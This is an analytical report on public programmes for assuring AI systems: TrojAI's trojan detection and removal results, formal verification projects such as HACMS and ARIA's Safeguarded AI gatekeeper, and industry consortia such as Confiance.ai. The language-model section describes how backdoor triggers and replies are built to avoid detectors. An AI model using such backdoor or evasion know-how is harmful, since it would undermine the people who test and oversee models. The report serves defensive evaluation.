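The best method's score of 0.52 overstates how well it removes trojans. The first part of the formula counts as 1 for a clean model, since there is no trojan to remove, so software that changes nothing gets full marks on every clean model. The leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so software that returned all 21 unchanged would score about 0.43. An entry under the name of NIST's sample program scored 0.45.

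A low success rate for the known trigger also does not prove that the trojan is gone. The evaluators can measure S because they planted the trigger, but a buyer who does not know the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem, and that some vulnerability may remain after any repair.

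### Large language models

The detection scores for language models look much better than the removal scores. In the April 2024 round, detectors from Purdue and SRI each had a perfect AUC of 1.00. Yet the final report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete" and too computationally intensive.

The perfect scores come from only 12 test models. If half of them contained trojans, a detector scoring models at random would have had a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so the result was almost certainly not luck. But six trojans are too few to estimate how often a detector would miss one. Even if a detector had caught all six using a threshold fixed in advance, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, the upper limit at 95% confidence under the exact formula behind the 3/n rule.

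The trojans in that round were also unusually easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that led to a fixed reply, and the models had learned these so thoroughly that they tended to complete the whole phrase after its first word. Purdue's detector, BAIT, exploits this by trying each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and looking for one that the model continues with unusual certainty, whatever the question. Looking for the hidden reply instead of the trigger makes the search much smaller. In a wider test on 125 language models, including the 12 from TrojAI, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

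The evaluators then made the task harder. In a later design, a fixed phrase still triggered the trojan, but the model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an imaginary product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no single reply for a detector to find. Other researchers have built trojans that respond to a topic instead of particular words. A detector cannot find these by searching for a fixed phrase in the user's prompts or the model's replies.

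"Obsolete" is therefore too strong for trojans with fixed replies, which BAIT can find in models of up to about eight billion weights, but it seems fair for more flexible trojans. The largest models in TrojAI had nine billion weights, far fewer than the biggest commercial systems. Larger models take more computation to search and have more places to hide a trojan.

### What remained after the last round

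The last round dates from December 2024. The programme left behind its published models, the software for running the tests, and many research papers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) also includes models that the evaluators trained but did not use. It carries a warning that these models should not be considered high quality and may be unfit for their stated purpose. They may still help someone practise telling a trojan from bad training.

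Reese and colleagues claim that the programme's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, and that it helped turn trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. Researchers around the world have used the datasets to develop new methods. The leaderboard was open to outsiders from the start, but the final report admits that the programme engaged the research community less than it had hoped. This may be partly because outside teams had to register through an institution, package their detectors to NIST's requirements and wait for results, all to compete with groups that IARPA was paying to do the same work.

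The final report's main lesson for organisations that want to use AI in critical systems is that no single safeguard is enough. The report recommends checking where data and models come from, testing models before use, filtering their inputs and monitoring them in use. It also calls for a dedicated red team or a certification body to test models before they enter critical systems. A certification body could run hidden tests much as NIST did, and charge developers for them.

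It would have to keep making new test models, just as testers have to keep adding new attacks. A simple image model takes five to ten hours to train on a high-end processor, so replacing the 288 models in the February 2021 test set would take one processor 60 to 120 days. Language models need far more computing, which helps to explain why that round had only 12 to test. By the five tests of durability, TrojAI's procedure has a better chance of lasting than most of its detectors, since evaluators can apply it to new kinds of model by building new test sets. Keeping the published models online costs little, but continuing the procedure requires a permanent budget.

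## Programmes that replace tests with proofs

Evaluators have to keep renewing hidden tests, and a system that passes them may still fail on an untested input. In principle, formal verification avoids both problems by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. The proof covers every input that the assumptions allow.

Suppose a program copies incoming messages into a part of memory with room for 100 characters. A longer message could overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers often use this kind of mistake to take over a computer. A tester can send messages of many lengths and watch for errors. A verifier can prove that the program checks the length before every copy and rejects any message over 100 characters, so no message can cause an overflow. Showing that the program copies the right message requires a separate proof.

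DARPA first funded proofs about ordinary vehicle software, then about systems that learn from data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency for high-risk research, has since put £59 million into a more ambitious plan, in which AI helps produce the proofs.

### HACMS: proofs about vehicle software

DARPA ran HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) from 2012 to 2017. Its teams wrote software for quadcopters, cars and a helicopter, and used proofs to rule out whole classes of mistakes that attackers exploit. One important component was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can use. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed HACMS at DARPA, explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that seL4's designers had proved that its code behaves as specified and protects each program's data from the others.

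Because of this separation, the teams did not have to verify everything on board. If the kernel isolates a helicopter's camera software from its flight controls, a mistake in the camera software cannot bring the helicopter down. The red team tested this on Boeing's Little Bird, which can fly with or without a pilot. The team was given control of one part of the onboard computer system and tried to reach the flight controls from there, but failed.

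In the SoTA Letters piece *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, also reports that expert red teams could not break the verified flight software. These accounts come from insiders. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

The proofs covered only the kernel and selected components, and assumed that the hardware worked as described. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, lists attacks that fall outside proofs about code: deceiving staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' products, and picking up physical signals that a computer leaks. The proofs also did not show that an autopilot makes sensible decisions, since a verified autopilot will still follow a bad flight plan.

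The other limit was the labour that verification required. According to ARIA, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

HACMS therefore did well on the first test of durability but less well on adoption. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) describes an event where DARPA was still urging defence companies to use formal methods, eight years after HACMS ended. Amazon's cloud business, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Air Force sent speakers who already used them. Fisher, then still at DARPA, called them "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption". But she also announced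 seed funding for companies to try them, which suggests many had not yet seen enough reason to pay for the work themselves.

### Assured Autonomy: monitoring systems that learn

Engineers can write a precise specification for a program that copies messages, but specifying a neural network that recognises a runway is much harder because nobody can define in pixels what every runway looks like. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 for vehicles that contain such components.

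The programme's central idea was continual assurance. Engineers make a provisional safety case at the design stage, and a runtime monitor keeps checking during operation whether the evidence still applies. If a drone's developers trained and tested it only in clear weather, for example, the monitor can detect when the camera images no longer resemble the training data and hand control to a simpler program that lands the drone. The engineers also learn from the alarm which part of the safety case no longer holds.

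*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) examines an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. The team wrote a precise requirement for how closely the aircraft should follow the line, then used software to search a flight simulator for conditions in which the aircraft broke that requirement. In some cases it left the runway. The team traced the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure and improved its overall performance.

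This is useful engineering, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft will stay on the runway. Only the requirement was formal; the search was still a form of testing in a simulator, with the usual limits.

### The original design of Safeguarded AI

ARIA wanted to go further and provide numerical guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite range of plausible starting conditions, instead of relying on evaluations and red teams.

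Such a guarantee needs three things:

- A world model is a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world and how the AI's actions affect it.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely they may be.
- A proof certificate is evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. A simple program, the proof checker, can confirm it.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, just as a sudoku takes longer to solve than to check. Powerful AI could therefore search for the proof without anyone having to trust the AI, because the checker would reject an invalid proof. People would still have to audit the world model and the specification, because the guarantee depends on both.

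In one example of a specification, Dalrymple counts only harm that the AI adds:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The three parts form a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within the proven limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a wider family of methods built from a world model, a specification and a way to verify one against the other.

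Dalrymple looked for applications, such as power grids, with well-understood science, good measurements and existing controllers to compare against. By the end of the programme, ARIA hoped to beat current practice on both performance and robustness in at least one field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. The larger hope was to persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only inside systems like this.

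### A battery controller, step by step

For example, an AI might earn money by charging a grid battery when electricity is cheap and discharging it when prices are high. To avoid damage, the battery must always hold between 10 and 90 megawatt-hours (MWh). All the figures in this example are invented.

Every five minutes the AI chooses how much energy to add or remove, up to 5 MWh. The grid also draws or supplies up to 1 MWh automatically to balance small changes in demand. If E is the stored energy, u the AI's choice and w the automatic change, the world model is:

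E after five minutes = E + u + w, where w is between −1 and 1

The specification requires the stored energy, E, to stay between 10 and 90 MWh. A simple backup controller ignores prices and moves E towards 50 MWh, by up to 2 MWh at a time. The gatekeeper allows the AI's choice, u, only if E + u is between 11 and 89, which leaves room for the largest automatic change in either direction. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

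| Stored energy | AI's proposal | Possible result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MWh | Remove 5 | 44–46 MWh | Allow |
| 14 MWh | Remove 2 | 11–13 MWh | Allow |
| 14 MWh | Remove 5 | 8–10 MWh | Refuse; the backup adds 2, giving 15–17 MWh |

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the battery starts within its limits. If the gatekeeper allows the AI's choice, the battery is still within them five minutes later. If the gatekeeper refuses, the backup keeps the battery within them, because at either limit it can move the charge 2 MWh back towards the middle while the grid pushes it the other way by at most 1 MWh. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the battery never leaves the permitted range.

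This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the guarantee will still hold if the operator retrains the AI or replaces it with a different model. Few other assurance methods transfer so easily to new kinds of model, which is the second test of durability. Dalrymple describes a similar design, in which the system switches to a proven backup if a check fails or takes too long.

### What the guarantee depends on

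Suppose a power station fails and the grid draws 3 MWh in five minutes. If the AI's last choice had left E + u at 11, the battery would fall to 8 MWh, below its limit. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions was false. The battery could also catch fire while holding an acceptable 50 MWh, because the model leaves out temperature.

The proof moves the problem of rare failures from the AI to the world model, and using probabilities does not remove it. Suppose engineers accept that the grid will occasionally draw or supply more than 1 MWh, and put the chance at one in a million in each five-minute period. A year has 105,120 such periods, so the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 10%. To show from past records alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 years without such an event, by the 3/n rule.

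Engineers can sometimes avoid this by relying on a physical limit. If the equipment connecting the battery to the grid cannot carry more than a certain amount of power, the proof can use that amount as its worst case. But with automatic changes of up to 3 MWh, the backup would need to move at least 3 MWh at a time, and the gatekeeper would have to keep E + u between 13 and 87. With a model this cautious, the AI would lose some profitable trades every day because of an event that might never occur.

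The larger the system, the harder it is to decide what the model should contain. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an outside survey of AI safety research, notes that the approach requires researchers to "solve ontology", meaning to work out which things exist and how to represent them. This is already difficult for a battery. A model of a hospital would have to cover patients, staff, drugs and equipment, and would need a definition of harm that doctors and patients could accept.

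ARIA replies that Dalrymple wanted a common mathematical language in which experts, helped by AI, could build models for particular tasks and correct them later, not a fixed list of everything in the world. During use, monitors would compare incoming measurements with the model, and so might detect the unusual draw on the grid before the battery reached its limit. Ammann concedes in her letter that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

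The reply is reasonable, but "guarantee" then has to be used carefully. A proof can give an operator mathematical certainty that the controller is safe in the model, but the operator still needs measurements, expert judgement and tests to be confident that the model matches the grid. The proof narrows what the operator has to worry about, which is valuable if the model is much simpler than the AI.

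### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA divided the programme into three areas, each intended to answer a common doubt about the approach.

| Original area | Doubt to answer | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Continues as "Tooling", with more money |
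| Machine learning: AI that builds models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Provably safe AI would not be competitive | Cancelled |
| Applications: products for real users | Nobody would use it | First projects continue; new money goes to cybersecurity |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for the machine-learning area published that April, offered £1 million for up to five small teams to spend three and a half months planning. A single non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. The organisation would need strict security, because AI that can plan safe actions in complex systems might also help someone to attack them. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

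In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway. He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose no winner. The chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive at the time agreed.

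ARIA next changed the applications area, deciding not to hold the planned second call for work on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA says the assumption has proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

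In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme's thesis published in May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

The tooling teams are building an open-source system for many AI agents to work on proofs at the same time. It would store models, specifications and proofs together, and could require a valid proof before accepting a change. Other teams are designing ways for people to inspect specifications, because mistakes there matter most once machines write the proofs. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, which are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's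 *Funded projects*.

The cancellation also left a gap in maintenance. Under the April 2025 timetable, the software teams were to finish in August or September 2027 and hand their code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain. That organisation will no longer be set up. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source tools among the programme's unresolved questions.

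### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA has a good technical reason to start with software. A proof about a program needs a model of how engineers' code runs on a computer that engineers also designed, whereas a proof about a power grid needs a model of weather, demand and equipment. ARIA calls the possible attacks bounded when an attacker can only send data through a network, so researchers can, in principle, describe all of them.

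Attackers are also getting better tools. ARIA cites a test in which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities one at a time helps, but defenders need time to install each fix.

AI may also reduce the work needed to write proofs. ARIA reports on a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. For each one, AI models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. These scores do not measure whether the specifications correctly described what the programs should do.

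Ammann illustrates the difference with a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is important, but a program that left every file at its original size could have it too. The proof also does not cover malicious files that the program did not compress itself, so a security team would need further proofs for those.

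The call offered £20 million on these terms:

- Three to six building teams, which ARIA calls blue teams, would each receive about £2.5–3.5 million to write important security software and prove its key properties.
- A separate red team would receive £2–3 million to attack all the results. No organisation could do both jobs.
- Work would run in eight-week cycles until the end of November 2027. Teams would build and verify for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and the last week would go to reviewing the results and choosing the next target.
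- Building teams would own their software but have to publish their specifications and proofs.

The red team can watch the building teams' work throughout, so it has the knowledge that an adaptive attacker needs. Its task includes looking for gaps in the specification and assumptions. This is the programme's best answer to the critics, because the proof depends on both but does not test them.

**Example – a private network**

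One of ARIA's suggested targets is the software that controls which devices on a private network can connect to each other. The team would prove that a device can reach only what the access policy permits, and that it loses access once an administrator removes it.

The proof would assume that the encrypted connections work and that each device belongs to the person named in the records. Even if the proof were correct, an attacker who persuaded a help desk to register a stolen laptop could still enter the network. Stopping that attacker would require a separate check on registrations.

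ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without deception or tampering with suppliers. Even perfect software would therefore prevent less than half of that cost.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page doesn't list award sizes or results, and the first projects were not due to start until September. If all eight are building teams, they would cost £20 million even at the bottom of the advertised range, leaving nothing for the red team unless some awards are smaller or ARIA has added money. The red team could also be short of time, since ARIA planned for it to handle three to five building teams at once.

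ARIA says it expects to fund a small number of further projects but may make no awards in a given round. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the next deadline for building teams as 31 October 2026.

### What the first energy, health and telecommunications projects produced

ARIA designed the first application projects to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, not to deliver finished products. The larger second phase would have focused on two to four fields and delivered products or real trials by the end of 2027.

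The best-documented project is SAILS, a health project led by the start-up HASH that studies supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products, but does not report a controller in use or any reduction in cost or delays.

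In energy, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on coordinating batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps on the grid. A second Oxford project planned to use PRISM, an established tool for verifying systems that involve chance, to check AI that manages business processes. The announcement describes both projects' aims, but their results are hard to find. Results are also hard to find for telecommunications, one of the fields ARIA invited applicants to work on.

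Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The others have finished the preparation but, like many projects funded by small grants, have no second stage to apply for. A library of supply-chain models can still be useful to a company such as HASH, which has its own customers, but a model of a local grid needs an operator willing to maintain it as people install new batteries and solar panels.

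### Good management, or a plan that aged too fast?

Cancelling the machine-learning award looks like good management. ARIA had committed no more than £1 million to the planning phase, and had told applicants from the start that it might fund nobody. If it had gone ahead, the winner would have spent two years adapting AI models while general-purpose ones improved. In the results that ARIA and Ammann cite, models with no special training for the task wrote verified programs, which supports the decision to cancel. However, the competition was also open to teams without planning grants, and any that prepared a bid got nothing for their work.

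Dropping the second phase on physical systems is harder to defend. Better AI can help an engineer model a grid, but someone still has to measure the grid, agree on what counts as unsafe and persuade an operator to try the controller. Faster progress in AI arguably makes this work more urgent. ARIA's explanation concerns how developers release powerful models, which matters much less to a grid operator who wants to know whether an AI can run a battery safely. The programme may still return to energy, transport or medical devices, which the new thesis lists as later targets, but it has little more than a year left.

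The change also made the programme's claims easier to support. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of proving things about software, but not that anyone can specify safety for a hospital or prove useful limits on the behaviour of an AI that manages one. ARIA originally set out to address both of these doubts, among others.

Some parts of the plan have lasted longer than others. The competition for the £18 million opened in June 2025 and was over by November. But since the first thesis, the plan has been to have an untrusted AI search for proofs and a small, trusted program check them, an approach that becomes more useful as AI improves. A funder could reasonably commit to the checker and the specifications for several years and buy the AI in short contracts. ARIA's eight-week cycles come close to this.

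Adoption takes much longer than eight weeks. ARIA will judge building teams partly on whether they have a credible route to use. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. Neither step pays for engineers to repair the affected proofs whenever a verified program's code changes. At the rate of the original seL4 work, 1,000 new lines of code would take about three person-years to verify, so few owners will keep their proofs up to date unless AI has made the work far cheaper by then.

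## Consortia of industry and researchers

Firms have more reason to keep using an assurance method if they helped develop it on their own products. This is one argument for funding a consortium, in which the state and a group of firms share the cost, the firms supply real problems, and the members pool the results. Sharing the cost also eases a firm's worry that paying for a test will help its competitors, because the competitors pay too.

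The main example is Confiance.ai (*confiance* means trust), a French programme that ran from January 2021 to September 2024. Its members developed a method for building AI into products and factories where mistakes could be serious, and software tools for applying the method. Germany has funded related work with a narrower technical goal, and the UK has funded related work in which universities play a larger role.

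### Who paid for Confiance.ai, and who took part

In July 2018 France's Innovation Council chose two national "grand challenges" on AI. One was to find ways to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them more reliable. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, this challenge funded the Confiance.ai programme, a separate programme on the safety of autonomous vehicles, and an effort to bring more French firms into the bodies that write AI standards.

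Confiance.ai had 13 founding members. Nine were companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, and four were research organisations. One of the research organisations, IRT SystemX, also ran the programme. Start-ups and university laboratories joined later, bringing the total to nearly fifty.

The trade publication ActuIA reported a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024 and quoted a minister as saying that €30 million came from the state's Future Investment Programme. If the €30 million was part of the €45 million, the state paid two-thirds. If the nine founding companies had split the remaining €15 million equally, each would have paid about €1.7 million for a share in €45 million of work.

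Companies of this size could have afforded the programme without a subsidy. A better justification for the funding is that they published the results under open-source licences, which a firm working alone would have had little reason to do. To measure what the subsidy added, an evaluator would need to know how much each company would otherwise have spent on its own methods and whether it would have kept them private.

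The final accounts may not resolve this. The Cour des comptes found that both grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the government did not fully track the money or the results.

### The method, step by step

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), a paper from the programme's first year, divides work on a machine-learning component into six steps. The table applies them to an imaginary system that inspects welds.

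| Step | What the engineers settle | Example for weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specification | Where and in what conditions the component may operate | One type of joint, two approved cameras, a stated range of brightness |
| Data engineering | Whether the data cover those conditions | Pictures from every shift, with enough examples of rare faults |
| Algorithm design | What kind of model to use, and what it does when unsure | A classifier that can pass a weld to a human inspector |
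| Implementation | Whether the model behaves the same on the final equipment | The factory computer gives the same answers as the laboratory's |
| Evaluation | How well the component performs, including under altered conditions | Tests with glare, blur and a slightly tilted camera |
| Deployment | How to notice when the evidence no longer applies | A monitor that detects pictures outside the permitted conditions |

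The later steps depend on the specification. If engineers specify only "factory lighting", they can't tell whether the training pictures cover it or how much glare to include in the robustness test. A stated range of brightness lets them check both and gives the monitor a definite limit.

A written specification of the domain also makes distribution shift easier to manage. A third camera would be outside the specification, so the engineers would know to collect new pictures and repeat the evaluation before using it.

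IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists nine groups of the consortium's software, organised by engineering task. They include tools for managing data, testing robustness, explaining a model's answers and measuring its uncertainty. The consortium's method extends an existing engineering standard, so manufacturers can add it to their usual process.

### Weld inspection at Renault

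Renault had already shown that AI could check welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where a person did the checking, especially for critical welds. *Confiance.ai Day*, a March 2024 release from CEA-List, one of the research partners, describes the Renault trial as the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The partners used the programme's tools to assess robustness, explanations and monitoring.

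The release contains neither robustness figures nor any indication of whether the managers changed their minds. They would have needed such figures to decide.

**Example – a welding line (invented figures)**

A production line makes 10,000 welds a day, of which 20 are faulty. In normal light the AI misses 2% of faulty welds, or about two every five days. In strong glare, which affects a tenth of production, it misses 15%. Over ten days it misses an average of 6.6 faulty welds, three of them in glare.

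The factory adds a monitor that recognises glare and sends the affected welds to a human inspector. If the inspector catches every fault, this prevents three misses in ten days but requires inspecting 10,000 welds. The extra inspection may be worthwhile for a weld that holds a seat belt in place but wasteful for one that holds a trim panel, and the factory might do better to install a blind to block the glare.

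The robustness test provides the 15% figure, but the decision also depends on how common glare is, how many welds are faulty, and what harm a missed fault would cause. A consortium has an advantage because the manufacturer knows these facts, which a university laboratory usually doesn't.

Air Liquide counts gas bottles from camera images, and rain, snow and darkness caused errors. In a trial, its engineers used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the images and to make night scenes look like day, then ran the original model on the cleaned images without retraining it. CEA-List reports precision above 98%, the only figure published from the trial. It does not report the precision before the images were cleaned, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

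Leaving the model unchanged preserves the existing evidence about how it performs in good conditions. However, the cleaning software is now part of the system, and it could erase a bottle along with the snow or add one that isn't there. A wrong count is tolerable in a bottle inventory, but an aircraft maker that wanted to clean runway images this way would need a separate assurance argument for the cleaning software.

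Thales worked on finding objects in aerial images. It added synthetic images to the training data and used the programme's trust scores to assess and monitor performance. CEA-List calls these initial steps towards industrial use, although the programme was in its fourth year and due to finish within months.

### What the programme left behind

The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the programme produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, applied to about a dozen industrial use cases. These include autonomous landing, predictive maintenance and object detection for self-driving cars.

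Other counts differ. In March 2024 CEA-List reported 120 documents and more than 60 software components, 30 of which the programme had developed itself. The Cour des comptes counted more than 100 components online, at varying levels of maturity. The three organisations may have defined a component differently. About half of the components CEA-List counted came from elsewhere, and the programme evaluated them and made them available together. This helps engineers who would otherwise have to compare dozens of research prototypes. None of the counts shows how many tools a manufacturer could install and rely on today.

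Before the funding ended, the partners began planning a permanent organisation to host the tools. They first proposed a foundation. Six of them (Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) then led a one-year trial with support from France 2030, the national investment plan. They made about 30 open-source releases in four quarterly rounds and tested a membership scheme. The European Trustworthy AI Association was founded in Brussels in September 2025 as a non-profit organisation.

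By November 2025 more than 30 organisations had joined. They include companies in defence, manufacturing, education and certification, and research laboratories in eight countries, among them Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada. The French tools now have a host that can continue after the original funding ends, as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has had since IBM moved it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation.

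The association shares the cost of maintenance, training and expert support among its members. Its 2025 summary includes no income figure. As a rough estimate, maintenance would cost €1 million a year, or about €33,000 for each of 30 members, if each of the 50 tools took a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs €80,000 a year. A large manufacturer could pay that, but a university laboratory or a start-up might not be able to. The association could also maintain only the few tools that members use most.

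Some former partners sell related services. ActuIA's account of the programme's next phase mentions compliance tools from Airbus Protect, help with industrial use from Sopra Steria, and a specialised master's degree taught by CentraleSupélec and IRT SystemX. The partners also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. These businesses could fund continued use of the method without grants.

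Users who had no part in developing the tools are harder to find. The association's summary lists no outside firm that uses them in a product, though a company can download open-source software without telling anyone. AIoD, an EU-backed platform for sharing AI resources, offers the association's members a place to publish their work and access to data and computing power, which may bring the tools to more engineers. A purchasing contract or a safety case that relies on one of the tools would be better evidence of adoption.

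### Germany: pedestrian detection and a quality standard

Germany's federal economics ministry supported the consortium behind KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a project that concentrated on one task, detecting pedestrians from a car. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the project's aim as a stringent and provable safety argument for AI functions in highly automated driving. "Provable" here means that evidence supports each part of the argument, a weaker requirement than mathematical proof.

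Such an argument might start from the claim that the car detects pedestrians in its path early enough to stop. The engineers list the ways a neural network could make this claim false. For example, it may overlook people partly hidden by parked cars, or be confident when it is wrong. For each weakness, they choose a measurement and a remedy, then measure again to check that the remedy worked. The results become evidence in the assurance case, where any weakness without a satisfactory result remains a visible gap.

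The project used synthetic data, meaning computer-generated street scenes, because real recordings contain too few of the situations that matter most. To measure how dusk affects the detection of children standing between parked cars, for example, engineers can simulate 1,000 such scenes in daylight and the same 1,000 at dusk. If the detector finds the child in 980 of the daylight scenes and 900 of the dusk scenes, the light must be responsible, because nothing else changed. The simulator also records each child's exact position, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

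These results apply to real streets only if the generated pictures resemble real ones in the ways that affect the detector. Engineers can test this by comparing the detector's performance on generated pictures with its performance on a smaller set of real ones. If the detector performs worse at dusk than in daylight in the simulator but not on the road, the simulator is unreliable for measuring the effect of dusk, however many scenes it produces.

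*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), a paper from the consortium, also examined whether a car could rely on several detectors instead of one. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, both fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. The paper found that neural networks doing the same task tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, even when researchers train them separately. Giving the networks different views of an object reduced this overlap but did not make their failures independent. The finding extends Knight and Leveson's result for ordinary software to neural networks, and any manufacturer can use it to question a supplier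 who multiplies two detectors' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

The consortium published its final summaries of methods and assurance strategy in 2022. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), which adapts a standard engineering process to AI, cites them. The citation shows that the work is still available and relevant, but not that a car maker has used it to approve a detector.

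Whether others adopt the assurance case also depends on what regulators and standards require. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, already links parts of an assurance case to measurements taken in use, so a bad measurement can show which part of the argument has failed. In 2022, the EU aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases. A company that supplies both the autonomous-product and aviation industries might have to present the same evidence in two forms.

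The engineering academy acatech ran Mission KI, a later and broader German initiative, with federal money. The initiative's products include a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk category, covering areas including data quality, reliability, transparency and human oversight. A hospital could use the standard for a chatbot that books appointments, but would need stronger evidence for a tool that diagnoses cancer.

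"Mission" here means a group of measures, including support for start-ups and better access to data, with the general goal of strengthening AI in Germany. Combining several instruments is what a mission should do, but this goal is much less definite than having every hospital use independently tested diagnostic AI, so it is difficult to tell when the mission has succeeded.

### The UK: a university-led variant

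In the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, universities led the research and companies took part as partners. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, supported a central hub led by the University of Southampton and teams at other universities that studied subjects such as resilience, security, verification and trust.

This arrangement makes it easier to study questions that no manufacturer would pay to answer, such as who should be responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. It also makes it less likely that a finished tool will have a ready user. Renault supplied the problem and employed the quality managers who would have to approve the system, whereas a university team may have to find such people after it has written its paper.

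Responsible AI UK, a research programme also led from Southampton, has since written a joint white paper with the French programme's successor. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* covers accountability, regulation, putting trustworthy AI into practice and designing it with the people it affects. Involving those people is a useful addition to an engineering method, because patients or passengers may notice that a specification is wrong even when the system has passed every test against it.

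### Partners judging their own methods

The companies that supplied Confiance.ai's use cases also helped to develop the method and reported how well it worked. IRT SystemX ran the programme, contributed research to it and co-founded the association that now promotes the results. Such an arrangement can give too favourable a picture even if everyone is honest, because companies have little reason to publicise failed trials.

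Industrial partners have one reason to judge methods strictly. If Renault trusted a bad inspection system because of a poor method, it would pay for the repairs. Its managers' reluctance suggests they took this risk seriously. But a company can judge a method strictly in private and publish only the favourable results, so outsiders gain little from its caution.

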